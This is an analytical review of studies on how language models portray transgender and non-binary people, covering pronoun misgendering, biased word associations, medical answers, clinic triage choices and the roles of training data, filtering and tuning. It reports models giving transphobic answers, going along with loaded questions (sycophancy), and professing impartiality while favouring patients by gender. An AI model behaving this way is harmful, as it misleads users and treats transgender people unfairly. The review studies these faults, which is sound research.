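Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025), in *Gender Trouble in Language Models*, ran this test on 16 models from the GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, Llama and Mistral families. The models ranged from about 60 million to about 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). None had been through the post-training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot.

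Each test sentence began by naming a person's sex characteristic, as in "The person who has testosterone is". Five of the ten openings named characteristics usually considered male, such as a prostate or XY chromosomes, and the other five named characteristics usually considered female. Hafner and colleagues calculated the probability of seven endings: "a man", "a woman", "transgender", "nonbinary", "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit". Models split uncommon words into pieces, so the probability of "nonbinary" might be the product of the probabilities of "non", "bi" and "nary".

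In the five largest models, one from each family, the most probable of the seven endings was always "a man" or "a woman". The Llama and Mistral models matched men with male characteristics and women with female ones in all ten cases, and the others did so in most.

That result alone is not very damaging, since most people with a prostate are men. The comparison with unrelated words is more damaging. Hafner and colleagues also measured the probability of 47 nouns that don't refer to people, including "windscreen" and "courthouse". In the largest T5 model, all five terms other than "a man" and "a woman" were consistently less probable than the typical noun. In Mixtral, the largest Mistral model, this was true of "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit". In *Do language models have an issue with gender?*, Hafner mentions "pepperoni" as another word to which models often gave a higher probability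 than such terms.

The comparison is imperfect because the list included "nonbinary" but not "non-binary" or "a nonbinary person", so it missed some of the ways a sentence could mention such a person. Words made of several rare pieces also tend to get a low probability, although the researchers reduced this problem by choosing comparison nouns of 9 to 13 letters. But "The person who has testosterone is windscreen" is nonsense, so a gender term that gets a lower probability than "windscreen" is very improbable.

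### Larger models and biological sex

Hafner and colleagues also gave each model an overall score for how closely it tied gender to sex. The score compares the log-probabilities of endings that fit the usual link, such as "a woman" after "has a uterus", with those of all other endings. It was positive for all 16 models and rose with size, from 0.42 for the smallest T5 to 3.22 for Mixtral. The rank correlation between size and score was 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect match.

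A positive score was almost guaranteed, however. The other endings include five uncommon terms, so a model that ignored the opening and knew only which words are common would also score above zero. A different comparison in the same study avoids this by keeping the ending and changing the opening:

score = log P("a man" | "The person who has estrogen is") − log P("a man" | "The person who has testosterone is")

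A negative score means that testosterone makes "a man" more likely, and the general frequency of the phrase "a man" does not affect the score. Most scores for "a man" were negative, more consistently in the larger models. Scores for "a woman" tended to be positive. For the other five terms, the smaller models often leaned slightly towards female characteristics, while the larger ones showed no consistent pattern.

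The models do associate gender with sex, and the association seems to strengthen with model size. Differences in training data between model families could explain part of this correlation, but within each family the largest model had a higher overall score than the smallest. Hafner and colleagues conclude that building bigger models won't make their representation of gender more inclusive and may make it less so.

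Whether this is a fault depends on how an application uses the association. The association holds for most people, and a larger model has learned it more firmly. It causes problems when the model applies it to people who are exceptions, including some who are not transgender. In a summary of the study, Hafner and colleagues give the example of a model that links "woman" rigidly to "uterus" and misjudges the needs of a woman who has had a hysterectomy.

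Hafner argues that developers' attempts to remove sexist output from modern models have left the underlying concept of gender unchanged. That may be right, but the results from these 16 models can't establish it, because the researchers tested the models without the post-training that developers use to remove such output. They would need to compare the same model before and after post-training.

### Which illnesses the models connect with whom

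The same method can show what else a model associates with people outside the default. Hafner and colleagues used openings such as "The person who is nonbinary has" and followed them with 110 terms for illnesses, 70 physical and 40 mental. They compared each probability with the one for a man:

score = log P(illness | "The person who is nonbinary has") − log P(illness | "The person who is a man has")

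The models generally linked the transgender and non-binary terms more strongly with mental illnesses than with physical ones. The gap was statistically significant for all five terms in the largest RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Mistral models, but for only some of them in the largest T5 and Llama models. In GPT-2, the word "transgender" raised the probability of "post-traumatic stress" more than any other illness, and lowered the probability of "coronavirus". Mixtral linked parasitic worms more strongly with a man than with any of the transgender or non-binary terms.

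Part of this may reflect real differences. Researchers have linked the discrimination that transgender people face to higher rates of depression and anxiety, and Hafner and colleagues didn't compare their scores with medical statistics. But being transgender doesn't protect anyone from coronavirus. The likelier explanation is that people rarely mention someone's gender identity when writing about an infection but often do when writing about mental health. Body dysmorphia, a preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance, was among the three most strongly associated illnesses eight times across the largest models. It's easily confused with gender dysphoria, a different condition with a similar name.

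This resembles the pattern in the stories. The models associate ordinary illnesses and purchases with "a man", but connect a non-binary person with conditions that writers discuss alongside gender. Hafner and colleagues warn that a medical system built on such a model could mistake a transgender patient's physical illness for a mental one, but they measured short sentences and didn't test any diagnoses.

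### When the default overrides a pronoun

Misgendering often results from the same default, even though the text has already given the person's pronoun. Ovalle, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *I'm fully who I am*, studied it by having models continue openings such as "Casey is an American actor and they are known for their roles in film" and checking whether the next pronoun matched the one in the opening. They tested "he", "she", "they" and neopronouns, which are newer pronouns such as "xe", "ey" and "fae".

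| Model | Matched "he" or "she" | Matched "they" | Matched a neopronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82% | 46% | 10% |
| GPT-Neo | 84% | 37% | 17% |
| OPT | 94% | 47% | 61% |
| ChatGPT (early 2023) | 96% | 95% | 74% |

OPT's result for neopronouns is misleading because the model often repeated the opening. When the three older models did not keep "they" or a neopronoun, they tended to use "he" or "she", and openings with "xe" led mainly to "he". The models also did better with "they" when the opening described a stranger, such as "the cellist in my orchestra", than when it used a name. One model's match rate was 22% with names and 67% with descriptions. English speakers have used "they" for unfamiliar people for centuries, and the models apparently learned that use better than "they" as a named person's own pronoun.

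Ovalle and colleagues also tested how the three older models responded to a disclosure of gender. They used openings such as "Casey is genderfluid and", then ran the continuations through Perspective, an automated tool that detects rude or disrespectful text. It flagged 6% of the continuations about transgender and non-binary identities and 2% of those about men and women. The rate was 16% for "genderfluid" and 11% for "genderqueer", but only 3% for "transgender" and "nonbinary", slightly less than the 4% for women. Almost 99% of the mentions of genitals were in texts about transgender and non-binary people. Seven of the nine identity groups were transgender or non-binary, so equal treatment would have put most of the mentions there, but not nearly all.

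### What happens when a chatbot rewrites a text

*ProText* (Kotek, Bowler and colleagues, 2026), a newer study from Apple, suggests that the problem is not limited to users of neopronouns, despite ChatGPT's 95% for "they". For the study, 100 people in Ireland, India and the United States wrote 640 texts, mostly in the style of messages and emails. The study calls them long-form, although they average only 66 words. Each text is about a person identified by a name, job, title or family role, and refers to them with "he", "she", "they" or no pronoun.

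In April 2025, the researchers had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite every text twice, once as journalism and once as humour. Newer models have since replaced both. The researchers distinguished misgendering, which changes a gender given in the original, from gendering, which adds one where the original gave none. They used a model as a judge to help with the counting, but it was unreliable, especially for texts without pronouns, so they also checked its answers by hand.

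When the original used "he" or "she", the models misgendered the person in fewer than 5% of cases. When it used "they" or no pronoun, they often added "he" or "she". If the job or name had a gender stereotype, the added pronoun always matched it, so a nurse became "she" and a doctor became "he". For people with no strong stereotype, such as a "healthcare worker", the models chose "he" more often than "she". Gemini's humorous version of one message called a social worker of unstated gender "the nice lady". In another message, the writer used "they" for a Mrs. Thompson. GPT-4o changed this to "she" in its own sentences but left "they" in a quotation, so the article used both pronouns for her.

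Some of these cases are more serious than others. Rates were highest for titles and family roles, and the study counts it as gendering when a model uses "she" for a "Mrs." who had no pronoun in the original. Many readers would consider that a reasonable inference. The social worker is a better example of an unfounded guess, and replacing a stated "they" is plainly an error.

A further 2.2% of the outputs had other problems. One text said that Eli Thompson had cooked dinner for "the husband", and GPT-4o turned Eli into a woman waiting for "her husband". Gemini misread a "they" that referred to a new neighbour, Mr. Jackson, and wrote about "the Jacksons". Kotek and colleagues also found that the models sometimes removed a gender, but only when it went against a stereotype or there was no strong stereotype. For example, one text mentioned a florist and "his card", and the output called the florist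 "they".

Continuing a sentence about Casey is a different task from rewriting a message about Mrs. Thompson, so the comparison with the 2023 figures is rough and doesn't show that OpenAI's models got worse. But doing well on the simpler task evidently didn't mean doing well on the harder one. Kotek and colleagues left out neopronouns, partly because the models still had trouble with "they".

The texts also leave out combinations that matter a great deal to transgender people, such as a man called Emma or a mother who uses "he", because the people writing the texts found them confusing. The figure of under 5% therefore doesn't cover someone whose pronoun seems to conflict with their name. Ungless and colleagues saw this problem in their first trials, when a chatbot used "she" for a character called Beth although the prompt had specified "he".

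### Does the default simply mirror the population?

The best defence of the cisgender default is that it's usually right. If about 99 people in 100 are cisgender, a user who asks for a story about "a person" probably expects a cisgender one. The survey respondents who wanted chatbots to match the population would have to accept this defence too, because such a chatbot would still give about 99 users in 100 a cisgender character. The 40 ChatGPT texts contain no evidence against it.

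A chatbot can guess correctly most of the time without mirroring the population. If it always chose the most likely kind of person, it would write no transgender characters in a million stories, whereas mirroring the population would produce about 10,000. The models in *ProText* seem to choose the most likely option. They never introduced "he" for a stereotypically female job, even though some nurses are men. GPT-4o also tended to choose the more likely option when Jang and colleagues had it pick between A and B.

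The low probabilities that Hafner and colleagues found are also hard to explain as a reflection of the population. A model that reflected a 1% share would give "transgender" a much higher probability than "windscreen". A good explanation is that language models learn how often people write something, and hardly anyone writes "The person who has testosterone is nonbinary". If so, the default reflects writing habits more than the number of people in a group.

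The appeal to the user's intentions is reasonable for invented characters, since someone who asks for a bedtime story and gets a cisgender hero still gets what they asked for. It fails when a chatbot rewrites a message and changes "they" to "she", because the user has already stated the pronoun. If the original gives no pronoun, the user presumably wants the same facts in a new style, so the chatbot can repeat "the social worker" or use "they", as GPT-4o did when it wrote that a local resident had "announced their engagement". A wrong guess about a real colleague misgenders them, a harm that doesn't arise with an invented character.

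Population figures also can't explain why chatbots state pronouns only for transgender characters, or why a request for a cisgender character produced a poem about embracing a new gender. These studies haven't tested whether population figures could explain the absence of transgender characters. A direct test would need at least 300 separate life stories with no gender in the request, and closer to 3,000 if the text identified only one in ten transgender characters as transgender.

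## Testing answers to questions about transgender people

People also ask chatbots factual questions about transgender people. An auditor can check whether an answer is true, but a true answer can still present transgender people as a problem.

QueerAF's *Understand the LGBTQIA+ news* (2026) describes Claude's answer to a question about how much risk transgender women pose to cisgender women in public toilets. Claude called the physical risk "statistically negligible", which settles the question. It then moved on to whether transgender women should be there at all, describing toilet access as one of the UK's "most highly contested" debates and setting out the views of campaign groups on both sides.

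It seems reasonable for Claude to include a sentence of background, since most people who ask that question have probably come across it in the public debate. It is hard to measure when the background becomes the main subject.

### What QueerAF counted

The toilet question was one of the 168 that QueerAF and Chloe Turner put to the three chatbots. The questions covered history, safety, policy, healthcare, personal experience and politics. Parsons reports that 94% of the 504 answers contained at least one legal or medical term. The legal terms included the Equality Act and the Supreme Court's 2025 ruling on it, and the medical terms included the NHS and diagnostic language.

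The team had suspected that the answers would be largely transphobic, but they weren't. According to QueerAF, the researchers rated four in five answers fully accurate and found nothing acutely harmful in two-thirds. The articles don't include this figure, but at least 13% of the answers must have been both fully accurate and acutely harmful, since a third contained something acutely harmful and only a fifth fell short of full accuracy. The ratings depend on the team's own idea of harm, but they suggest that checking only for accuracy would have missed a good part of what the researchers considered harmful.

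Turner's explanation is that the chatbots' "neutral middle" consists of "institutional registers", the kinds of language used in settings such as courts and clinics. In Turner's view, quoting a judge or a health service lets those authorities settle the question, even though it looks like a way to avoid taking sides.

This argument works well for questions about experience. If someone asks why a friend seems happier since changing her name, even an accurate paragraph on the Gender Recognition Act would be out of place. The argument works less well when an institution decides the matter. A court ruling affects which toilets a British school may offer whether or not transgender people agree with it, and an answer that left it out would mislead a parent.

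The result about the Cass Review, a 2024 report on the NHS's gender services for children and young people in England, is less prominent than the 94% figure but more informative. About a fifth of the answers with legal or medical terms (roughly 95) used the review as their source, and only a handful of those mentioned that anyone disputes it. QueerAF calls the review "widely discredited", which is too strong, since NHS England accepted its recommendations. But the review has serious critics, and any reader can check that an answer omitting them is incomplete.

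### Why the 94% is hard to interpret

One term was enough for an answer to count. Suppose an answer has 20 sentences and each has a 13% chance of containing a legal or medical term. The chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.87^20 ≈ 94%

QueerAF's figure is therefore compatible with answers in which seven out of eight sentences contain no such term, and with answers that discuss nothing else. Like the word counts for stories, it doesn't show whether an answer treats being transgender as an illness or denies that it is one.

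Many of the questions also couldn't be answered well without discussing law or medicine. An answer about waiting times for hormone treatment, for example, would be bad if it never mentioned the NHS. But this doesn't explain the whole result. Even if half the questions had needed a legal or medical term and every answer to them had contained one, 88% of the remaining answers would still have contained one.

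The more serious problem is the lack of a comparison. Three chatbots each answered 168 questions once, giving 504 answers, all to questions about transgender people. Answers to similar questions about pregnant women or disabled people in Britain would probably often mention the NHS and the Equality Act too. Turner's case would be very strong if only 30% of those answers contained such a term, but if 90% did, the 94% would mostly reflect how chatbots write about any group with legal protections.

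### A design that would isolate the frame

An auditor could start with everyday questions that don't involve law or medicine, such as what to give a colleague as a leaving present or how to get to know a new neighbour. The auditor would ask each question first without describing the person, then with the person described as cisgender, transgender, deaf or Muslim. The deaf and Muslim versions are included because these identities, like being transgender, differ from what people usually assume by default. If the chatbot adds advice on disability law when asked about a present for a deaf colleague, it is treating minorities in general as legal matters.

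A second set of questions would need law or medicine, so that a chatbot couldn't pass by avoiding both subjects. The auditor could then report two error rates:

intrusion rate = answers that bring in law or medicine needlessly ÷ all answers to questions that don't need it

omission rate = answers that leave out law or medicine ÷ all answers to questions that need it

A chatbot that mentioned doctors in every answer would have an intrusion rate of 100% and an omission rate of zero. Subtracting the intrusion rate for "a colleague" from the rate for "a transgender colleague" would show how much the identity term adds to the rate. Recording what share of each answer is legal or medical material would also help, since a passing mention of the NHS does little to change the subject.

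Callihoo, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?*, ran a test quite similar to this one. They took 50 real questions that people sent to therapists about depression, anxiety, self-esteem and break-ups. They used three versions of each question: the original, one that began with "I identify as straight", and one that began with a disclosure such as "I am a lesbian". In March 2026 they sent every version to ChatGPT 5.3 three times, in a new chat each time. They counted a feature if it appeared in at least one of the three answers.

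| Feature | Original (of 50) | Straight (of 50) | LGBTQIA+ (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the person's identity | 1 | 2 | 39 |
| Focuses on identity unnecessarily | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Treats the person unfairly because of identity | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Leaves the question partly unanswered | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Refuses to answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The practical advice was broadly the same in all three versions, but the explanation around it differed. When a gay man asked why he could no longer laugh, ChatGPT suggested that being gay "can add an extra layer" and brought up social pressure and past rejection, neither of which he had mentioned. When a straight person asked about the winter blues, ChatGPT said that being straight made no difference.

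Nine questions got answers that focused unnecessarily on identity in the LGBTQIA+ version, compared with none in the straight version. If the label made no difference, there would be about a 0.4% chance of all nine results going in the same direction, the same as nine coin tosses all landing the same way. The size of the effect is less certain. A question counted if at least one of its three answers mentioned the person's identity, so 39 questions out of 50 could mean that anywhere from 26% to 78% of the answers did.

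Mentioning an identity isn't a fault in itself, since a person who opens with "I am a lesbian" may be glad for the chatbot to acknowledge it. Unnecessary focus on identity is the better measure, but it depends on judgement, and the coders agreed on only about 85% of their classifications before discussing them.

When a woman asked whether the voices in her head would ever stop, ChatGPT answered as if she had asked about being bisexual, which she hadn't mentioned. Callihoo and colleagues treat this as something the model made up. But they used the ordinary app with its default settings, and ChatGPT can carry information from one chat to another when its memory is on. If it was on, that detail may have come from a different test question. Auditors should switch memory off to rule this out.

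The test covered gay, lesbian, bisexual, queer and transgender people together, so it doesn't give a separate rate for transgender people. It is still good evidence that a 2026 version of ChatGPT treated one kind of disclosure as relevant but not the other.

### Are chatbots hostile?

*Transphobia is in the Eye of the Prompter* is the most direct test of whether chatbots are hostile to transgender people. In late 2023, the researchers asked ChatGPT and Llama 825 questions taken from Quora, a public question-and-answer site. They chose Quora because questions written by academics would mostly show how academics ask. According to Northeastern University's *When asking LLMs questions on trans issues, the answers may surprise you* (2026), most of the answers were supportive even though most of the questions were hostile, but about 12% of the answers were openly transphobic.

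So the models didn't simply repeat the hostility of the questions. This counts against the claim that chatbots are generally hostile, as do QueerAF's ratings of much newer models. But with 12% of answers openly transphobic, someone who received ten would have a 72% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.88^10 ≈ 0.72). Users who asked friendlier questions may have seen fewer such answers, and developers have long since replaced the models.

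Some of the worst answers were bizarre. In one, a model presented itself as a 60-year-old Black woman and gave a transphobic reply that seemed unrelated to the question. The models had little trouble with simple requests, such as how to use "they" for someone.

The researchers considered the subtler faults more common than the open hostility. For instance, an answer could defend a transgender woman's rights throughout and still describe her as a man who became a woman, and many readers wouldn't notice the problem. Michael Ann DeVito, one of the researchers, thinks the models learned from a lot of outdated text and compares them to "poorly informed allies" who "haven't done the reading".

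Recognizing these faults took knowledge of the community. Cisgender members of the team, whom DeVito calls very good allies, sometimes missed problems that the transgender members noticed. The transgender members didn't always agree with one another. These differences matter for any audit that relies on raters or a model judge. If the raters are all cisgender, the audit will probably undercount subtle faults.

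However, a disagreement doesn't by itself show who is right. The researchers relied on their own knowledge of the community to judge the answers, so another team might judge them differently. An auditor could have each rater work alone, publish the rates for cisgender and transgender raters separately, and print the disputed answers with the raters' reasons. Readers could then decide whether cisgender raters had missed real faults.

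### When both sides appear

The paper recommends that developers abandon the "value-neutral" approach, in which a chatbot gives all sides of a question. DeVito gives the example of a chatbot that reports the success of gender-affirming care and then adds that the user has a right to disagree. DeVito thinks this gives undecided people a false impression, because "the science is actually really settled".

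Whether a chatbot should present more than one side depends on the claim. Surveys find high satisfaction among people who have had gender-affirming procedures, and a chatbot shouldn't present that finding as one opinion among several. But researchers still disagree about how good the evidence is for medical treatment of under-18s, so a chatbot that called the question settled would be misinforming people. The question about toilets has a factual part (how often anyone gets hurt) and a political part (who should be allowed in), and only the political part calls for presenting different sides. The survey by Ungless and colleagues found that many transgender and non-binary people want a chatbot to take the pro-trans side on the political part too.

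Presenting several views can also cause harm when one of them tells people how to do something harmful. QueerAF reports that chatbots describe conversion therapy, the attempt to change someone's sexuality or gender, as a pseudoscience, but also explain why people receive it anyway and whom to contact. Both parts might be accurate, but the second could help a parent arrange it.

The wording of a question can also invite a one-sided answer. *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models* (Chang, Srivathsa and colleagues, 2025) included two loaded requests, one to explain why puberty blockers are dangerous for a transgender child and one to explain why they aren't. A third asked neutrally about benefits and risks. Some models overstated the risks when the request assumed danger. The tendency to go along with a user's apparent opinion is called sycophancy. Because of it, the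 same model may seem alarmist to one user and reassuring to another, and an auditor who asks only one version of a question can't tell how much the wording affected the answer.

### Sympathy as a frame

A supportive answer can bring in hardship that the user never raised. For example, Ungless and colleagues found an exchange about children and "transgender ideology" in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. ChatGPT recommended empathy, but also described transgender people as "marginalized and vulnerable".

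The user had asked about a parent's wishes. The description may be true, and it is relevant because it gives a reason to teach children kindness. But it introduces transgender people as a group in need of protection, when they might equally be the children's teachers or neighbours. It also probably did little to persuade this user, since a parent who worries about an ideology may see such a sentence as part of it. A transgender reader may recognise in it the familiar victim from the stories.

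This factual answer uses marginalisation framing, which a hostility score would miss. A test like the one with the Quora questions would count the answer as pro-trans. One conversation with an old model shows only that such framing can occur. To find out how often it occurs, an auditor would have to ask ordinary questions about parents, schools and colleagues, and count the answers that mention vulnerability when the user hadn't.

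### When a medical frame belongs

A transgender man who asks whether testosterone will make him infertile wants a medical answer that takes account of his being transgender, but his gender is irrelevant if he has a runny nose. In their test, Chang and colleagues sorted clinical situations by whether the patient's identity should affect care, and by whether doctors have historically shown bias in such cases.

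The test had 38 prompts, some single questions and some invented patient notes. Of these, 21 included an identity and 17 were matching versions without it. In one pair, the model had to write to a patient with anxiety about giving up smoking. The patient was non-binary in one version and a man in the other, and the two messages should be much the same. In another pair, the question was whether a standard estimate of kidney function is accurate for a trans man. His being transgender matters there only if he takes testosterone, and perhaps not even then, so a good answer must not assume that he does.

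Earlier tests often opened with the patient's identity, as in "a lesbian patient". Models tend to build their answers around whatever comes first, so this could exaggerate the effect of the identity. Chang and colleagues put the identity where a clinician would normally write it, sometimes well into the notes.

Medically trained reviewers then judged the answers of Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o and a version of GPT-4 that Stanford's hospitals used. Depending on the model, 9 to 13 of the 21 answers to prompts that mentioned an identity were inappropriate (43% to 62%), compared with 8 to 11 of the 17 answers to prompts that didn't (47% to 65%). Mentioning an identity made no clear difference on this measure. The models did poorly on both kinds of prompt, most often because of factual errors.

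The overall rate doesn't distinguish between kinds of error, however, and the reviewers found more severe bias in the answers to prompts that stated an identity. One answer listed borderline personality disorder first among the possible diagnoses for a transfeminine patient, while the answer for a man without a stated transgender identity didn't include it. Another recommended freezing sperm to a transgender man considering testosterone, though he would have eggs to freeze. A developer who told the model to ignore gender might prevent the first error, which came from making too much of the patient's gender. That instruction wouldn't prevent the second, because the correct answer depended on the patient being a transgender man.

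Chang and colleagues also cite a larger study of emergency cases, in which models recommended mental health interventions for LGBTQIA+ subgroups six to seven times as often as was clinically appropriate. This is consistent with the link between transgender identities and mental illness that Hafner and colleagues found in word probabilities. The recommendations are more worrying than the word probabilities because they can affect a patient's care.

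### Who gets the appointment

*Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models act on such associations. The study used seven models in English and Spanish: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3, a smaller version of each, and Llama 3 70B. Developers have since released newer versions of all seven.

The researchers first asked the models directly whether it was right to attribute good qualities to cisgender people and bad ones to transgender people. All seven rejected the idea. The researchers then gave the models lists of five positive and five negative words and had them put either "cisgender" or "transgender" beside each one. They scored the results like this:

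bias = share of the "transgender" words that are negative + share of the "cisgender" words that are positive − 1

If a model gives "transgender" four negative words and one positive word, and "cisgender" the reverse, the score is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. An even split scores 0, and the maximum is 1. Most scores were above zero in both languages, and the bias was consistent in the categories for appearance, risk and truthfulness.

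The risk category is the least convincing evidence of hostility. Its negative words include "suicide", "harassment" and "assault", which a model could link to transgender people because they are often the victims. The score can't distinguish this focus on hardship from a portrayal of transgender people as dangerous. The appearance and truthfulness words are more convincing evidence, because linking "repulsive" or "fake" to transgender people repeats an insult.

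In the second task, the models managed the queue at a clinic. They had to choose between two invented patients, one cisgender and one transgender, given only each patient's name, age, sex recorded at birth and gender. The task presented 100 pairs in both orders for each of eight services.

| Service | Whom the models favoured | What happened when they had to explain |
|---|---|---|
| HIV, other sexually transmitted infections, mental health | Transgender patients (both OpenAI and both Gemini models) | Little change, or a stronger preference in mental health |
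| Gynaecology and breast care | Cisgender patients (most models, but not Grok 3 mini) | Often a weaker preference |
| Prostate examination | Cisgender patients (Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was close to even) | Often a weaker preference |

The models had also answered beforehand that they would not put either patient first. This suggests that a chatbot's answers about its principles are a poor predictor of its choices.

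The explanations show two mistakes. For gynaecology, GPT-4o chose a cisgender woman over a transgender man because she matched the clinic's "typical patient demographic". For a mental health crisis, it chose the transgender patient because transgender people often face "unique mental health challenges". Hirsch and colleagues acknowledge that a model's explanation may not reflect how it made the choice, but the reasons match the pattern of results.

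Even if the models had nothing else to go on, real group averages were a weak basis for judging how urgently two patients already in the queue needed care. Most gynaecology patients are cisgender women, but the fact that few transgender men visit a gynaecologist is almost no evidence of how urgently this one needs to. Averages are somewhat more useful for mental health, because transgender people have higher rates of depression and that risk might carry over to the people waiting, but they would still be a poor substitute for asking each patient what was wrong.

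In a further test, the researchers gave both patients equally urgent symptoms. The preferences weakened but didn't disappear. Real clinics usually know why a patient has come, so the effect in practice would probably be closer to this weaker result. It could still put a transgender man further back in a gynaecology queue each time two cases looked equally urgent.

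## Finding the causes and changing the outputs

A developer who wants to change how a chatbot portrays transgender and non-binary people has to find out where the portrayal comes from. It could come from the training text, the filtering of that text, later tuning, or the wording of the request. New training text won't help much if tuning brings back the same portrayal, and new tuning may be unnecessary if a clearer request is enough.

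### What writers put in the training text

Writers mostly mention that someone is transgender when gender is the topic. This can affect a model a great deal even if every writer behaves reasonably. Suppose that 1,000 texts each include a transgender person. Gender is the topic of 100 of them, and 95 of those use the word "transgender". The other 900 are about subjects such as football, tax or pets, and only 18 of those use the word. The word therefore appears in 113 texts, and 84% of those are about gender, although only 10% of the texts overall are. A model trained on all 1,000 has no way to identify the transgender people in the other 887.

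These invented numbers illustrate how one writing habit could produce both complaints. The word "transgender" would introduce the topic of gender, and text without the word would seem to be about cisgender people.

Who wrote the text may matter too. Ungless and colleagues, like one of their survey respondents, blame text by people outside the community, some of them misinformed and others deliberately hostile, but they don't count how much of it there is. Dev and colleagues counted pronouns in the English Wikipedia of March 2021 and found "he" more than 15 million times and "xe" about 4,500 times. The pronoun "xe" was even rarer than that count suggests, because "Xe" was mostly the name of an organisation.

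The best evidence that models pick up such patterns from their training text concerns other groups. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge and colleagues (2021) studied C4, a collection of web pages that Google built to train language models. They asked a model trained on this text 294,000 questions comparing people from two ethnic groups, such as which of two women was a bad driver. The model tended to favour "Jewish" and disfavour "Arab". In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". The gap was smaller in New York Times articles (4.5 points) and absent in Al Jazeera articles.

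The bias in the text matched the bias in the model, but Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that one caused the other. The evidence is weaker still for transgender characters. Hafner and colleagues found low word probabilities in untuned models, which fits the explanation that the bias comes from the training text, but they didn't compare those probabilities with counts from that text.

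### What filters remove

Developers discard most of the raw web before training. One of C4's filters removed every page that contained any word from a blocklist originally written to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. The list included "sex", so the filter would have removed a page that defined "transgender" by referring to the sex recorded at birth, even if the page's tone was dry.

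Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the removed pages by topic, and only 31% were in groups with largely sexual content. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics. Words for sexual orientations were more likely to be on removed pages than words for races or ethnicities. In a small sample that the researchers read, 22% of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive. So the filter correctly removed most of these pages, but it also removed a good deal of ordinary writing about marriage and dating. The hand-checked figures don't cover pages about transgender people.

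It is harder to say what current filters do. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones usually describe the filters vaguely or not at all. The reports for GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2 mentioned no filtering of harmful text.

Stranisci and Hardmeier also ran seven filters on web pages collected in August 2024 and counted how many mentions of real, named people each one removed.

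| Filter | Western men | Western women |
|---|---|---|
| The blocklist used for C4 | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| Three classifiers that detect toxic language | 0.1–0.3% | 0.1–0.9% |
| Keep pages that resemble Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% |
| Keep pages that resemble those popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% |

They conclude that filtering affects women most. That is true of the blocklist and the toxicity classifiers, but the two quality filters removed far more text and affected men more. The results don't cover transgender people as a group, but they suggest that a search for missing text should start with quality filters, even though blocklists have attracted more criticism.

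*SLAyiNG* (2025), a study of queer slang, supports this. It compared how well a small Olmo model predicted slang terms with the quality and toxicity scores that filters had given to sentences containing them, and found a correlation only for the quality scores. A correlation doesn't establish the cause, and the study covers slang rather than stories. But a filter that scores formal prose higher could easily keep a news report about discrimination and drop a cheerful forum post about a haircut, which would leave a larger share of hardship in the remaining text.

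Some developers still use blocklists. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German model whose developers used word lists to remove profanity and a list of web addresses to exclude adult sites. Most of the rules in *Olmo 3* (2025) instead concern a page's form, such as its length or repetitiveness. The filtering for that model cut 252.6 billion web documents to 38.7 billion, so even a slight bias toward one kind of writing could remove a lot of text.

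Dodge and colleagues recommend that developers stop using blocklists. They also published C4 with and without the blocklist step. Researchers could train a small model on each version and compare the stories the models write to test whether filtering contributes to the focus on hardship, which is so far only an inference.

### What tuning adds

The evidence about tuning is better because researchers have compared the same models before and after it. In *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2024) tested two Llama and two Pythia models, each without tuning, after supervised fine-tuning, after direct preference optimisation (DPO), and after both. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate sample answers. In DPO, it learns from pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable and the rejected one less so.

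The researchers gave each model 90,000 openings, such as "Alex is genderfluid and", and had it continue each one five times. The openings combined 100 names, 50 gender identities and 18 ways of stating or disclosing an identity. A classifier marked whether each continuation showed the person in a negative light. The table gives the percentage of continuations about transgender and non-binary people that were marked negative, minus the same percentage for men and women.

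| Model | Untuned | Fine-tuning only | DPO only | Fine-tuning, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

All four models had a gap before tuning, so tuning didn't create the problem. In three of the four, the full sequence made the gap larger. Llama 13B's gap grew the most, and nearly all of that increase appeared after fine-tuning alone. DPO alone clearly reduced the gap in the two Pythia models. Ovalle and colleagues also count Llama 7B as an improvement, but a fall from 7.0 to 6.8 is too small to matter.

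In one example of this change, the untuned Llama 13B continued an opening about an openly bigender person (someone with two genders) by describing a transition as slow but important. After DPO, the model continued the same opening by describing a person "living a lie" who feared being fired.

To see how common such themes were, Ovalle and colleagues read a random sample of texts that had gone from neutral to strongly negative. Depending on the model, 11% to 27% of these texts had hardship as a theme, and 4% to 32% had social rejection. Because the sample included only texts that had become much more negative, these figures show how common the themes were among such texts, not how often tuning makes a text much more negative. A sample of texts that had improved would also be useful.

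Negative regard also isn't quite the same as a focus on hardship, since an ordinary story with an unpleasant hero could count as negative. Many of the openings made identity the topic too, for example by saying that Alex "came out as genderfluid".

It isn't clear what in the tuning data was responsible. Ovalle and colleagues searched the three datasets behind these models for terms such as "transgender" and found 1,043 examples in one, 250 in another and 12 in the third. The largest group came from Reddit and included debates about transgender athletes. Another dataset contained insults and sexual material meant to show a model what to refuse. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning on preferred answers alone, without the rejected ones for contrast, can teach a model to repeat that material. They didn't test this. Doing so would require removing those examples and tuning the models again.

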